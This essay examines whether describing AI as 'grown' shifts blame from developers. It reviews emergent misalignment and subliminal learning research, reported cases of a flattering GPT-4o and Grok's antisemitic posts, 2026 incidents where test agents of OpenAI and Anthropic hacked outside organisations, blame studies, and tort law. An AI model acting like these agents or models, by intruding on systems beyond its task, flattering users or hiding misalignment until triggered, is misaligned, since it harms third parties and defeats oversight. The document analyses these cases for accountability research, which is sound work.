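Schreiber and Goldstein think developers can avoid emergent misalignment through better training practice. They repeated the experiment of fine-tuning models on insecure code, using GPT-4o and 12 models with public weights, and found the effect consistently in only two of the 12, both very large. They also saved copies of the models at intervals during fine-tuning, and found that the models generally learned to write insecure code before becoming misaligned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the coding skill.

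Stopping training once a model has learned its task is ordinary good practice, so a careful developer might have avoided the misalignment without knowing about it. But Schreiber and Goldstein used a test for misalignment to choose the stopping points. In one run, the last safe point was step 8 of 40, where a developer who had never heard of the effect would have had no particular reason to stop.

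Later research has made some foresight possible. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a set of test questions before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the model still passed their test for misalignment but the toxic persona was already more active, which is a possible early warning. They caution that they knew which behaviour to look for, which a developer with a new fault wouldn't.

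A developer may think it has corrected a fault when the fault is only hidden. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour in their insecure-code model with only 120 examples of secure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that an almost instant recovery in its own experiments was largely an artefact of the length of the example answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide the bad behaviour until something in the conversation, such as a code template, brings it back.

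Surprise also stops being an excuse once a fault has been publicly reported. Before Betley and colleagues published their result in 2025, a company could honestly say it had no idea that fine-tuning a model on bad code might lead it to give murderous advice. A company that fine-tunes a model on unchecked code today can't honestly say that, even though nobody has a full explanation of why it happens.

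### What a column of numbers can carry

A developer worried about emergent misalignment can read its training examples and look for insecure code, but another 2025 discovery suggests that reading them isn't always enough. Cloud and colleagues had a model that was fond of owls write sequences of numbers, then filtered the sequences to remove anything connected with the trait. A second model trained on the filtered sequences also came to prefer owls.

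*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same thing happens with worse traits. Models that train on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned "teacher" model can become misaligned too. This is called subliminal learning, and it matters because developers often train one model on the outputs of another, a method called distillation.

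This is probably the best case for the defenders. A conscientious employee could read every line of the data and see nothing but numbers.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the two models starting from the same weights. Training the teacher to love owls also very slightly changes which numbers it writes, because the same weights produce both. If the student starts from those weights and learns to reproduce the slight changes, its weights move in the teacher's direction, and it develops a liking for owls too.

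Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point helps a great deal in passing a preference from a teacher model to a student, but isn't necessary. Using small models, they counted a run as successful if the student ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a comparison group. Among models of the same family, 97 per cent of runs succeeded when teacher and student started as the same model, and 19 per cent did when the two had different starting weights and had seen their data in a different order. The typical increase in successful runs was 35.3 percentage points in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

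They also identified part of the signal in the numbers. They counted how often the teacher began its sequences with each number, then replaced every number in a new set of sequences with one drawn at random according to those counts, which destroyed any pattern in the order. Students still picked up between 40 and 92 per cent of the preference in one family of models, and between 5 and 36 per cent in another. So part of the signal is that a model with a preference for owls uses certain numbers slightly more often. That makes the effect less uncanny than it first sounds, though a reader would find it just as hard to spot.

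Askin and colleagues found that misalignment passed to the student even when the student wrote all the text itself and the teacher only scored it. They conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher as well as the data. They also found that training on good examples, or with an aligned teacher, restored good behaviour. The developer chooses the teacher and can test both the teacher and the student before releasing the student. But such tests can find only traits that somebody thinks of, and few companies test for unusual ones such as a strong preference for owls.

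The habit of mentioning goblins also spread between OpenAI's models when one model's answers were used to train another, but anyone who searched that training data for "goblin" would have found the word. A word search would not reveal a trait passed on through subliminal learning, because the data would contain no word for it.

### How the cases compare

The ratings below reflect what a competent developer could have done with the methods of the time, which is sometimes more than the company did.

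| Case | Foresee | Detect before release | Explain afterwards | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o (2025) | Partly: a known risk, but not its size | Yes, with a test for flattery | Mostly, though the account is tentative | Yes, within days |
| Grok's antisemitic posts (2025) | Mostly: offensive replies were likely | Probably, by trying out the instructions | Partly: xAI and Musk differ | Mostly, by removing the instructions |
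| Goblins (2025–26) | No | Yes for later models, after the first signs | Yes | Yes, but after several releases |
| Emergent misalignment | No before 2025, partly since | Often, by asking unrelated questions | Partly | Often, but it may only be hidden |
| Subliminal learning | No before 2025, partly since | Only for traits that someone tests for | Partly | Yes for misalignment, in experiments |

The defenders are most persuasive when they argue that developers can't foresee a model's faults. Even in Grok's case, nobody could have predicted what the chatbot would post. But detecting a fault requires much less understanding of the weights than foreseeing one. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o for flattery without knowing what any weight did, just as the bridge's engineers could have sent volunteers across without a theory of swaying. A fault that nobody could foresee in detail can still result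 from a decision to skip a test or overrule a warning.

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, though. A few testers probably think something feels off before every launch of a large model, and a company that held back whenever one did would release nothing. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Putting off the goblin investigation was also reasonable, since a few silly metaphors weren't going to hurt anyone. The decision about GPT-4o is harder to defend because the update could affect people in distress, and because a test for flattery would have taken little effort compared with the harm it might prevent.

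Five cases can't show what proportion of faults developers could have prevented. Companies are more likely to publish a post-mortem when they have found a cause, which favours the critics. Researchers are more likely to publish an experiment when the result surprises them, which favours the defenders.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic explained the intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed a much more serious fault. Their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Either company could have said nobody can predict what a grown system will do.

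OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face and publicly claimed responsibility the next day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's August technical report as showing that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged it had not given the internal tests the same safeguards as its released models. OpenAI said its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning would probably have flagged the behaviour and let staff step in sooner.

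IANS quotes OpenAI as saying that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but Fortune quotes the same sentence with "could". The difference affects how much fault OpenAI conceded, because with "should" it admits that staff fell short of a standard, while with "could" it says only that things might have gone differently.

OpenAI mostly made itself the subject of its sentences when it described the background, writing that "we began" the training runs and "we would grant access" to a service for installing software. In the heading "A message board emerges", however, no one sets up the board, just as no one grows the surprising thing in Clark's "out grows something".

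One commentator described the activity of OpenAI's agents on the message board as the creation of several AI "civilizations". Critics objected that this took attention away from OpenAI's responsibility for its agents and its lax security. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) accepts that attention should stay on OpenAI, but thinks such metaphors are useful because they help non-experts understand why the incident was alarming. Cris Thomas, a security advocate at the software company Semgrep, was less forgiving. He pointed out in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* that humans, not the AI, rented the servers, designed the experiment and decided that it was safe to keep going after the warnings.

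Anthropic checked its own records after OpenAI's disclosure and found that three of its models had got into the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests, for leaving the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic also said the models had been through their usual safety training but had run without the monitoring and filters it normally uses to prevent misuse. It stopped all such tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and told Irregular and the affected organisations four days later.

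In its most direct statement about responsibility, quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic said that many factors contributed, but that "we're approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone". The company called this consistent with a "blameless postmortem culture". Engineers use that phrase for an inquiry that looks for causes without punishing individuals, so that staff will be honest about mistakes. This is sensible among colleagues, but the three organisations had no part in that arrangement. By saying "as if", Anthropic also accepts the work of fixing the problem without quite accepting the fault. That is weaker than the "full responsibility for our actions" that it takes in Claude's constitution.

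Both companies attributed the intrusions mainly to what people had done or failed to do. This counts against the idea that developers always blame the nature of their models when something goes wrong. It may also have been the more reassuring explanation. A customer can more easily accept that a supplier left a test computer connected to the internet and has since disconnected it than that the supplier doesn't know what its models will do next.

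Anthropic's models could reach real organisations because the internet connection was open, but that doesn't explain why the models attacked them when testers had only given them an exercise. Part of the answer lies in what training produced, so the defenders have a point here. But an outside commentator whom Chan quotes in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* thought people shouldn't be surprised by this kind of behaviour. He said that an AI given a goal and left to decide how to reach it will sometimes do things people never intended. A developer that expects this has a reason to check the internet connection before the test starts.

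## Whether wording changes whom people blame

If calling AI "grown" shifts responsibility away from developers, people who read that an AI system was grown should blame its developer less for a harm than people who read that it was built. A short questionnaire given to a few hundred volunteers could test this, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The nearest evidence comes from studies that compare AI described as an agent with AI described as a tool, software that learns with software that doesn't, and crime described as a beast with crime described as a virus.

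### Moved, added and lost blame

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller. One group of readers, told that engineers built the chatbot, rates the developer's blame at 70 out of 100 and the chatbot's at 10. A second group, told that the chatbot was grown, rates the chatbot's blame at 40. If the second group rates the developer's blame at 40, blame has shifted from the developer to the chatbot, which supports the charge that "grown" excuses developers. If it also rates the developer's blame at 70, it has only added blame for the chatbot.

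The second group might instead give the developer 40 and the chatbot 10, so that the total blame is lower. If growth language has any effect, it could well be this one, because nobody is to blame for a natural process.

Researchers can tell these outcomes apart only if they ask about each party separately. When participants have to rank the parties or divide 100 per cent of the blame among them, they can't assign more blame to the machine without assigning less to someone else.

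### Agents and tools

In 2018 Christie's sold a portrait for $432,500 after announcing that it "was created by an artificial intelligence". But a French art collective had selected, printed and marketed the picture, apparently using code by a 19-year-old programmer, who received nothing. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used the case to study how people divide responsibility.

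In their first study, all participants read the same description of how people make art with AI. Those who saw the AI as more human-like gave it more responsibility, an average of 4.75 compared with 3.03 among the rest. They also gave more responsibility to the technologist who created the learning algorithm, and no less to the artist. They therefore assigned more responsibility overall, but this is only a correlation between seeing the AI as human-like and assigning responsibility.

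In the second study, some of the roughly 320 participants read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, and others read about an AI artist that acted independently. Going by the published test statistics, the version with the independent AI lowered the responsibility participants assigned to the human artist by roughly 0.4 standard deviations, but raised the AI's by roughly 0.3 and the technologist's by about 0.35. (With a difference of 0.3, about 62 per cent of one group score above the other group's average.) When participants divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the humans involved, those who had read that version also assigned less to the artist and more to the technologist.

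The technologist wrote the learning procedure, and the artist ran it on a collection of pictures to produce a trained system. A developer such as OpenAI does both, so its blame could rise or fall. Epstein and colleagues also point out that their agent version changed both what the AI did and the words used to describe it, and they can't say which change mattered.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 people articles about language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or plainer language. They tried to change only the wording. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the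 AI itself from most to least responsible in short cases of harm, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies.

The wording made no detectable difference to the developer's rank, and the statistical evidence favoured no meaningful effect. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that a few loaded words lead people to excuse companies, but it is limited because a ranking misses any change in blame too small to move one party past another. Another 97 people read alarming articles about AI catastrophes, which made them think much worse of AI's effect on society but didn't change where they ranked developers either. People may have settled views about developers, or the question may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change.

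Both versions of the language-model articles also told readers that nobody fully understands these systems, which is what defenders say the growth metaphor conveys. Hou and colleagues therefore didn't test what happens when readers think engineers planned the whole system.

### Software that learns

In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Abi (2021) come closer to testing the difference between built and grown. They told 310 people that Twitter had mistakenly shown some users offensive tweets. One group read that employees chose which tweets to display, another that algorithms did, and a third that machine-learning algorithms did. The third group also read that such algorithms learn from past data and analyses.

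People had a better opinion of Twitter when algorithms were at fault (an average score of 4.76) than when employees were (4.20), but not when the algorithms used machine learning (4.21). If "grown" affects people the way "learned" did, the effect is the opposite of what critics claim. The gap between the two kinds of algorithm was about 0.36 standard deviations, about the same size as the effects in the art experiment.

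Srinivasan and Abi think that people see more of a mind in software that learns, hold it more responsible, and then think worse of the company. They found something similar when they gave an algorithm a human name. They had 372 people read that an investment company had lost its customers' money. Opinion of the company averaged 4.25 when a "financial algorithm program" had made the mistake, 3.74 when the program was called Charles, and 3.63 when a human manager had made it. If they are right, making the machine sound more like a person is a poor way to protect the company.

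The Twitter study may not show whom people blame, because it measured opinion of a brand, and people can think less of Twitter without blaming it for a particular harm. The explanation about minds is also doubtful in this study, because participants didn't rate the source of the error as significantly more human when the algorithm had learned. They may just have thought that a company takes a bigger risk when it lets software teach itself. That would be sensible, and it fits the defenders' argument that ignorance calls for more care.

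These studies still give critics some support. In one, 251 people read about a fault in Fiat Chrysler's cruise control, and their opinion of the company averaged 4.59 if a computer algorithm had caused it and 4.17 if employees had. Blaming an algorithm therefore seems to work as an excuse, at least a little. It worked less well when the task called for judgement. After a university wrongly rejected Asian-American applicants, opinion of it averaged 4.46 if an algorithm had used the wrong test scores and 3.76 if the algorithm had misjudged their personalities. Much of what people ask chatbots to do also calls for judgement.

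An AI system's opacity may also affect whom people blame, however the system is described. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports experiments in which a system's explainability affected how much participants blamed the system, its designers and its users.

### Where the machine's share goes

When people blame a machine, they often seem to blame its user less. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had about 160 people consider a case in which an AI hacks into bank accounts and rate each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 87 points and the AI 47. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, they gave the user 50 and the AI 74.

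The user's blame fell by 37 points, which is reasonable since the user had done less wrong. The AI's blame rose by 26 points, offsetting most of that drop. Participants rated the two on separate scales, so they could have raised the AI's blame without lowering the user's.

In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story. Participants judged the developer an important cause of the harm even though it was far removed from the hacking, and they saw the user as less of a cause than before. Their ratings of the AI didn't fall, so people could hold both the developer and its AI responsible once the story mentioned a developer. A slogan such as "AI is grown" might reduce blame just because it doesn't mention that a company was involved.

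In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each and divide the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI can't legally be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the other three to see who would get the AI's share.

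In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors first divided the blame the same way: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. They then reassigned the AI's 15 per cent in different ways.

| | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Second juror | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Third juror | 25 | 30 | 45 |

The first juror treated the AI's fault as the company's, and the second increased everyone's share proportionally. The third reduced the company's share and more than doubled the victim's.

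Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 73 per cent shifted some of its fault to the victim or the user, if the standard is that the deployer should absorb all of it. The figure is 27 per cent if raising everyone's share in proportion is also acceptable. In a clear case of the moved blame that critics describe, one juror gave 65 per cent of the fault to an AI that had deleted a business's data, and put no separate blame on the company behind it because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another juror blamed an AI for repeating confidential information, but limited that blame because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

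Some of this shift was unavoidable, because the jurors' percentages had to add up to 100. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't vary the wording, and their cases had no developer separate from the deployer. They do show that some people will blame a machine instead of a company even when no metaphor is used to encourage it. Seeing AI as human-like explained little of the shift, since jurors who saw more planning and self-control in the AI systems they used every day were barely more likely to blame the AI in the experiment (a correlation of 0.12, which could be chance).

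### Beasts and viruses

Outside AI, the best-known evidence that a metaphor can change people's reasoning is about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read about rising crime in an imaginary city. Some read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and others read that it was a virus infecting the city. Most people in both groups wanted tougher enforcement, but the share was larger among those who read about a beast.

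Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported that the metaphor also affected which solutions people chose from a list, and that very few of them thought it was important to their choice. Asking people whether the word "grown" influenced them may therefore tell us little. Public opinion about crime later shifted, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, still found an effect of the metaphor.

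Steen and colleagues (2014) ran their own versions of the crime experiment in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* and didn't find the effect. A single metaphor in a short text may have very little effect, so critics of the growth metaphor can't assume that a word with natural associations will change how people think.

Even where the virus metaphor for crime affects people's answers, it doesn't clearly support the critics' charge. A virus is natural, so by their reasoning the metaphor should make people stop looking for causes. Before the main experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 28 people what they would do about a literal beast or a literal virus in a city. Those who imagined a virus all wanted to investigate where it came from and take measures to prevent its spread. Those who imagined a beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. So a natural image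 can prompt people to look for the source of a problem. But the researchers didn't ask these participants whom they blamed, and crime in a city, unlike AI, isn't something a company makes.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would keep the harm the same and vary only how people hear about the AI. All participants could read about the chatbot and the painkiller, with one of four descriptions:

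- The company's engineers built the AI system.
- AI systems like this one are grown, not built.
- The company grew the AI system.
- The company's engineers know what they trained the system to do and how they trained it, but not always why it does other things.

The fourth description is close to the wording that Trott prefers. The experiment needs it because "grown" also tells readers that engineers can't fully predict the system, which may be a good reason to blame them less. If the second description reduces blame and the fourth doesn't, the metaphor causes the reduction. If both reduce it equally, people are responding to the engineers' ignorance, and plainer wording would make no difference. Comparing the second and third descriptions would show whether naming the grower matters.

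Half of each group should also read that the company had tested the chatbot thoroughly and found nothing wrong, and the other half that it had skipped a cheap test that would have caught the dangerous advice. Blaming the careful company less can be fair because nobody foresaw the fault. If "grown" also reduces blame for the company that skipped the test, the word is excusing carelessness, as critics fear.

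Participants would first say in their own words who was to blame, before a list of names could remind them of the developer. They would then rate the blame due to the developer, the shop that ran the chatbot, the customer and the chatbot itself, each on its own scale. Further questions would cover compensation, regulation and how powerful the system seemed. The researchers would also have to check that readers had taken in the description. *Blaming Humans and Machines* tried to vary how autonomous a system seemed, but had to drop the comparison because the variation didn't have the intended effect.

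The two sides would expect different answers, especially about the company that skipped the test.

| Question | Critics expect | Defenders expect |
|---|---|---|
| How much is the developer to blame? | Less after "grown" than after "built" or the plain statement | As much after "grown", or more |
| How much should the developer pay? | Less after "grown" | As much, or more, because it released something it didn't understand |
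| Should the law regulate developers more strictly? | Less support after "grown", if the harm seems natural | More support after "grown" or the plain statement |
| How powerful is the system? | More powerful after "grown" | No more powerful than after the plain statement |

Critics might disagree about regulation, because a system that sounds mysterious could frighten people into wanting more regulation. The results could also support one charge without the other. If "grown" made the chatbot seem more powerful but didn't change how much people blamed the developer, the metaphor would help advertise the chatbot without excusing its developer.

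If the effect is about as large as in the art and Twitter studies, the researchers would need 130 people for each description to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 400. Testing all four descriptions with both kinds of company would require eight groups, or roughly 3,200 people at 400 each. Even then, the experiment would measure only the immediate effect of reading one short text. Hou and colleagues give the same warning about their own result, since hearing a phrase for years may change people's minds too slowly for a single session to show it.

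## Liability for harm the developer did not foresee

Courts, unlike participants in an experiment, have to follow rules when they decide who pays for harm. To compare those rules, suppose that Anna has a toothache and asks a chatbot how many painkillers she can take in a day, mentioning that she is also taking a cold remedy. The chatbot suggests a dose well above the safe limit and doesn't warn her that the remedy contains the same drug. She follows the advice and damages her liver. No engineer wrote the answer or wanted the chatbot to give it. The company that trained the model also runs the chatbot, so no separate deployer shares the blame.

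Anna sues, and the developer replies that AI systems are grown, not built. Whether this reply helps the developer depends on the legal rule she sues under, which varies between countries and, in America, between states.

### Negligence

In a negligence claim, Anna has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. The injury also has to be of a kind that a reasonable company would have foreseen.

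In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by the probability that the precaution would have prevented it. Suppose Anna's chatbot causes four serious poisonings a year, each doing $500,000 of harm. For $300,000 a year, the developer could prevent two of them by testing the chatbot's answers about medicines and fixing the worst. That would avoid $1 million of harm, so skipping this work is careless. Paying pharmacists to read every medical answer before a user sees it might prevent all four poisonings, but the formula wouldn't require it if it cost $40 million to avoid $2 million of harm. Courts seldom have such figures, and juries mostly ask what a sensible company would have done.

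The developer could say that it grew the model and had no idea how often the chatbot would get doses wrong. But the developer could have found out by asking the chatbot a few thousand questions about medicines and having pharmacists check the answers.

It also doesn't matter much that nobody could predict the particular answer Anna got. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one in, and the resulting explosion burned him. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion wasn't. Wrong medical advice from a chatbot is foreseeable too, even when it comes about in an unexpected way.

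The developer has a much better defence if the fault is very rare. Suppose the chatbot gets doses right in every test and fails only when a user mentions toothache, a cold and a trip to Lisbon in the same message. No affordable test would have found this, so the developer probably took reasonable care. It would have the same defence if good testing had missed an obscure error in ordinary software.

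Opacity also helps the developer because Anna has to prove her case. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that requiring proof of negligence is one of the two main ways current law falls short on AI. (Tort law is the law of compensation for wrongs outside contracts.) Anna may be sure that somebody was careless but unable to say which precaution was missing or whether it would have saved her.

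In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Walters argued that a careful company wouldn't release such a system at all, but he hadn't shown what a reasonable company would have done differently, and the court refused to treat the release as careless in itself. Defamation has special rules, and the journalist had soon realised that the claim was false, so Anna might do better. Still, a plaintiff who argues that a developer's ignorance calls for more care won't win unless she can say what more the company should have done.

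### Defective design

Anna could instead claim that the chatbot is a defective product. Many American states require someone who challenges a product's design to identify a reasonable, safer alternative, such as a wider base for a ladder. Neither Anna nor anyone else can propose better weights. If her claim depended on doing so, that inability, which the growth metaphor describes, would be the developer's best defence.

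But a safer alternative needn't involve different weights, since the developer could have added a filter that sends questions about doses to a table checked by pharmacists. An earlier version of the model might also have answered correctly. When OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users, for example, it already had a safer alternative in the previous version, which it had been running until a few days before.

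California law makes this easier for plaintiffs. Once Anna shows that the design caused her injury, the developer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Saying that nobody knows why the model does what it does would do little to prove that. The developer can still try to prove it from test results, but only if it ran the tests.

Anna might use the developer's surprise against it. American law treats a product as defective if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took every possible care. The usual example is a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack. If a developer publishes rules for its model's behaviour, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and then says that nobody intended the answer Anna received, she can argue that the answer departed from the design. This argument is rather speculative, since the developer can reply that every user gets the same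 weights and Anna didn't get a bad copy, but it makes denying intent risky for the developer.

### Dynamite and Weil's proposal

Some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out has to pay for the harm even after taking every reasonable precaution. Weil's examples in *Your AI Breaks It?* are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. American courts apply this form of strict liability to uncommon activities that can create large risks for other people no matter how careful everyone is. Weil thinks developing the most capable AI systems should count as one.

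Under this rule, the growth metaphor hurts the developer. A plaintiff must show that the activity stays dangerous even when it is done carefully. A developer that says nobody can reliably predict or control what it grows has conceded much of this.

The rule doesn't fit Anna's case well, though. Only a few companies train the most capable models, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so a court might not regard running one as uncommon. The harm also has to come from the danger that justifies the rule. In *Foster v. Preston Mill*, a logging company's blasting frightened the mother minks on a nearby farm into killing their young. Washington State's supreme court decided in 1954 that the company wasn't strictly liable, because this isn't the sort of harm that makes blasting unusually dangerous. If courts decide that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous because it could attack a power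 grid or help someone make a biological weapon, they could likewise decide that strict liability doesn't cover a wrong dose of painkillers.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could pay compensation. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it or destroy the courts. He therefore proposes punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that courts can still handle.

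Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster (the numbers here are invented). The expected cost is $100 million, but no court will ever collect it. If the same danger is likely to cause about five smaller accidents, courts could add $20 million to the damages in each. The developer would then expect to pay for the risk of disaster even if the disaster never happened. Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, with requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk he was to give.

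The uncertainty that makes the proposal attractive also makes it hard to apply, because nobody knows whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. Damages would change a thousandfold depending on which figure a court chose. Weil accepts that his proposals are much more controversial than his account of existing law. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* because he thinks liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers create risks for other people without bearing the cost.

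### Horses, crops and chicken bones

The law has also long dealt with things that people literally grow or raise, and it seldom excuses the people in charge just because they didn't design them. In England, the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable for the damage it does, even if the keeper wasn't careless. The test is whether the species is dangerous, so a tiger's keeper can't avoid liability by showing that the animal had always been gentle.

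In many American states, a dog's owner is strictly liable if he knew or had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous. Some states hold owners strictly liable even without such knowledge. If courts applied the first rule to chatbots, Anna's developer could argue that it didn't know, or have reason to know, of the danger the first time its chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, but not after someone had complained.

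English law can be harsher still. In *Mirvahedy v Henley*, horses broke out of a field at night and ran onto a main road, where one collided with Mr Mirvahedy's car. The owners had fenced the field properly, and nobody found out what had frightened the horses. In 2003 the House of Lords still held the owners liable, by three votes to two, for behaviour they hadn't designed or intended, because the owners knew that horses can bolt when they panic.

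These rules apply to whoever keeps the animal, so they would cover a developer that runs its own model. Meta would benefit from the comparison because, when it published Llama's weights for others to run, it acted more like a breeder selling puppies than like a keeper.

European product liability law once treated growing things differently from making them. The European Community's 1985 directive made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products but exempted unprocessed farm produce and game, though countries could choose to include them. A jam factory therefore had to pay for harm from a defective jar even if it had been careful, while a farmer who sold contaminated strawberries might not. After mad cow disease destroyed many people's confidence in European beef, a 1999 directive ended the exemption. Lawmakers wanted to give people harmed by food the same protection as people harmed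 by manufactured goods, and they did so without deciding that farmers designed what they grew.

American courts have been slightly more willing to excuse a seller because a hazard was natural. In 1936 the California Supreme Court ruled against a man who had swallowed a piece of bone in a chicken pie, because chicken naturally contains bones. The court narrowed this rule in 1992. A natural bone still doesn't make the dish defective, but a diner can now sue the restaurant for carelessly leaving it in. Courts in many other states ask what a diner would reasonably expect to find.

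Anna asked about the dose because she didn't know the answer, so she couldn't have spotted the mistake. This is a problem for a developer who argues that mistakes are as natural to chatbots as bones are to chicken, and that everyone knows to look out for them, because a diner can look for a bone.

### The new European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It keeps strict liability and makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems used over the internet. It treats AI developers as manufacturers. It exempts free, open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

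A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect. Anna doesn't have to prove carelessness, and the directive doesn't require her to propose a better design. It covers her liver damage and would also cover medically recognised psychological harm or the loss of her personal files, but not purely financial losses or discrimination.

The directive nearly addresses the growth metaphor. It requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. An introductory note, which guides courts' interpretation, adds that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. The note concerns products that change after sale, whereas most chatbots' weights stay the same between updates. Still, it would be odd to treat a developer more leniently because its model was capable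 of the surprising behaviour from the start.

Telling users that AI is unpredictable doesn't help the developer much either. According to another note, a manufacturer can't avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. The directive also forbids contracts that limit what an injured person can claim.

If nobody can explain how the chatbot works, Anna's case can even become easier to prove. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose what it knows, and if the developer refuses, the court must presume that the chatbot was defective. If the technical complexity of the case makes it excessively difficult for her to prove the defect or its link to her injury, the court must presume whichever she can't prove, as long as she shows that it is likely. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a claimant who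 would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The developer can still try to rebut either presumption.

Anna's biggest problem may be that the chatbot harmed her with words. Under the directive, information isn't a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, which had advised readers to put grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that bad advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot's answer is information in the same sense, Anna may lose too.

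She could reply that her complaint is about how the software works. A writer made the mistake in *Krone*'s column, whereas the chatbot's answer came from a program that was supposed to produce safe answers. The developer would weaken its position by insisting that nobody wrote the answer, because that would make it look less like a newspaper column and more like a malfunction. Courts still have to decide how to distinguish advice from software.

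### Defects that nobody could discover

The directive does contain one defence that suits the growth metaphor. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance if a researcher elsewhere has already published a way to find the defect.

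In 2001, the English High Court interpreted the same defence in the old directive, in a case about another natural product, human blood. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The judge held that the defence didn't apply because the blood service knew that some donations carried the virus, even though it couldn't tell which. Other European courts needn't follow him. If they do, Anna's developer can't use the defence, because everyone in the industry knows that chatbots sometimes get medical facts wrong, even if nobody can predict which answers will be wrong.

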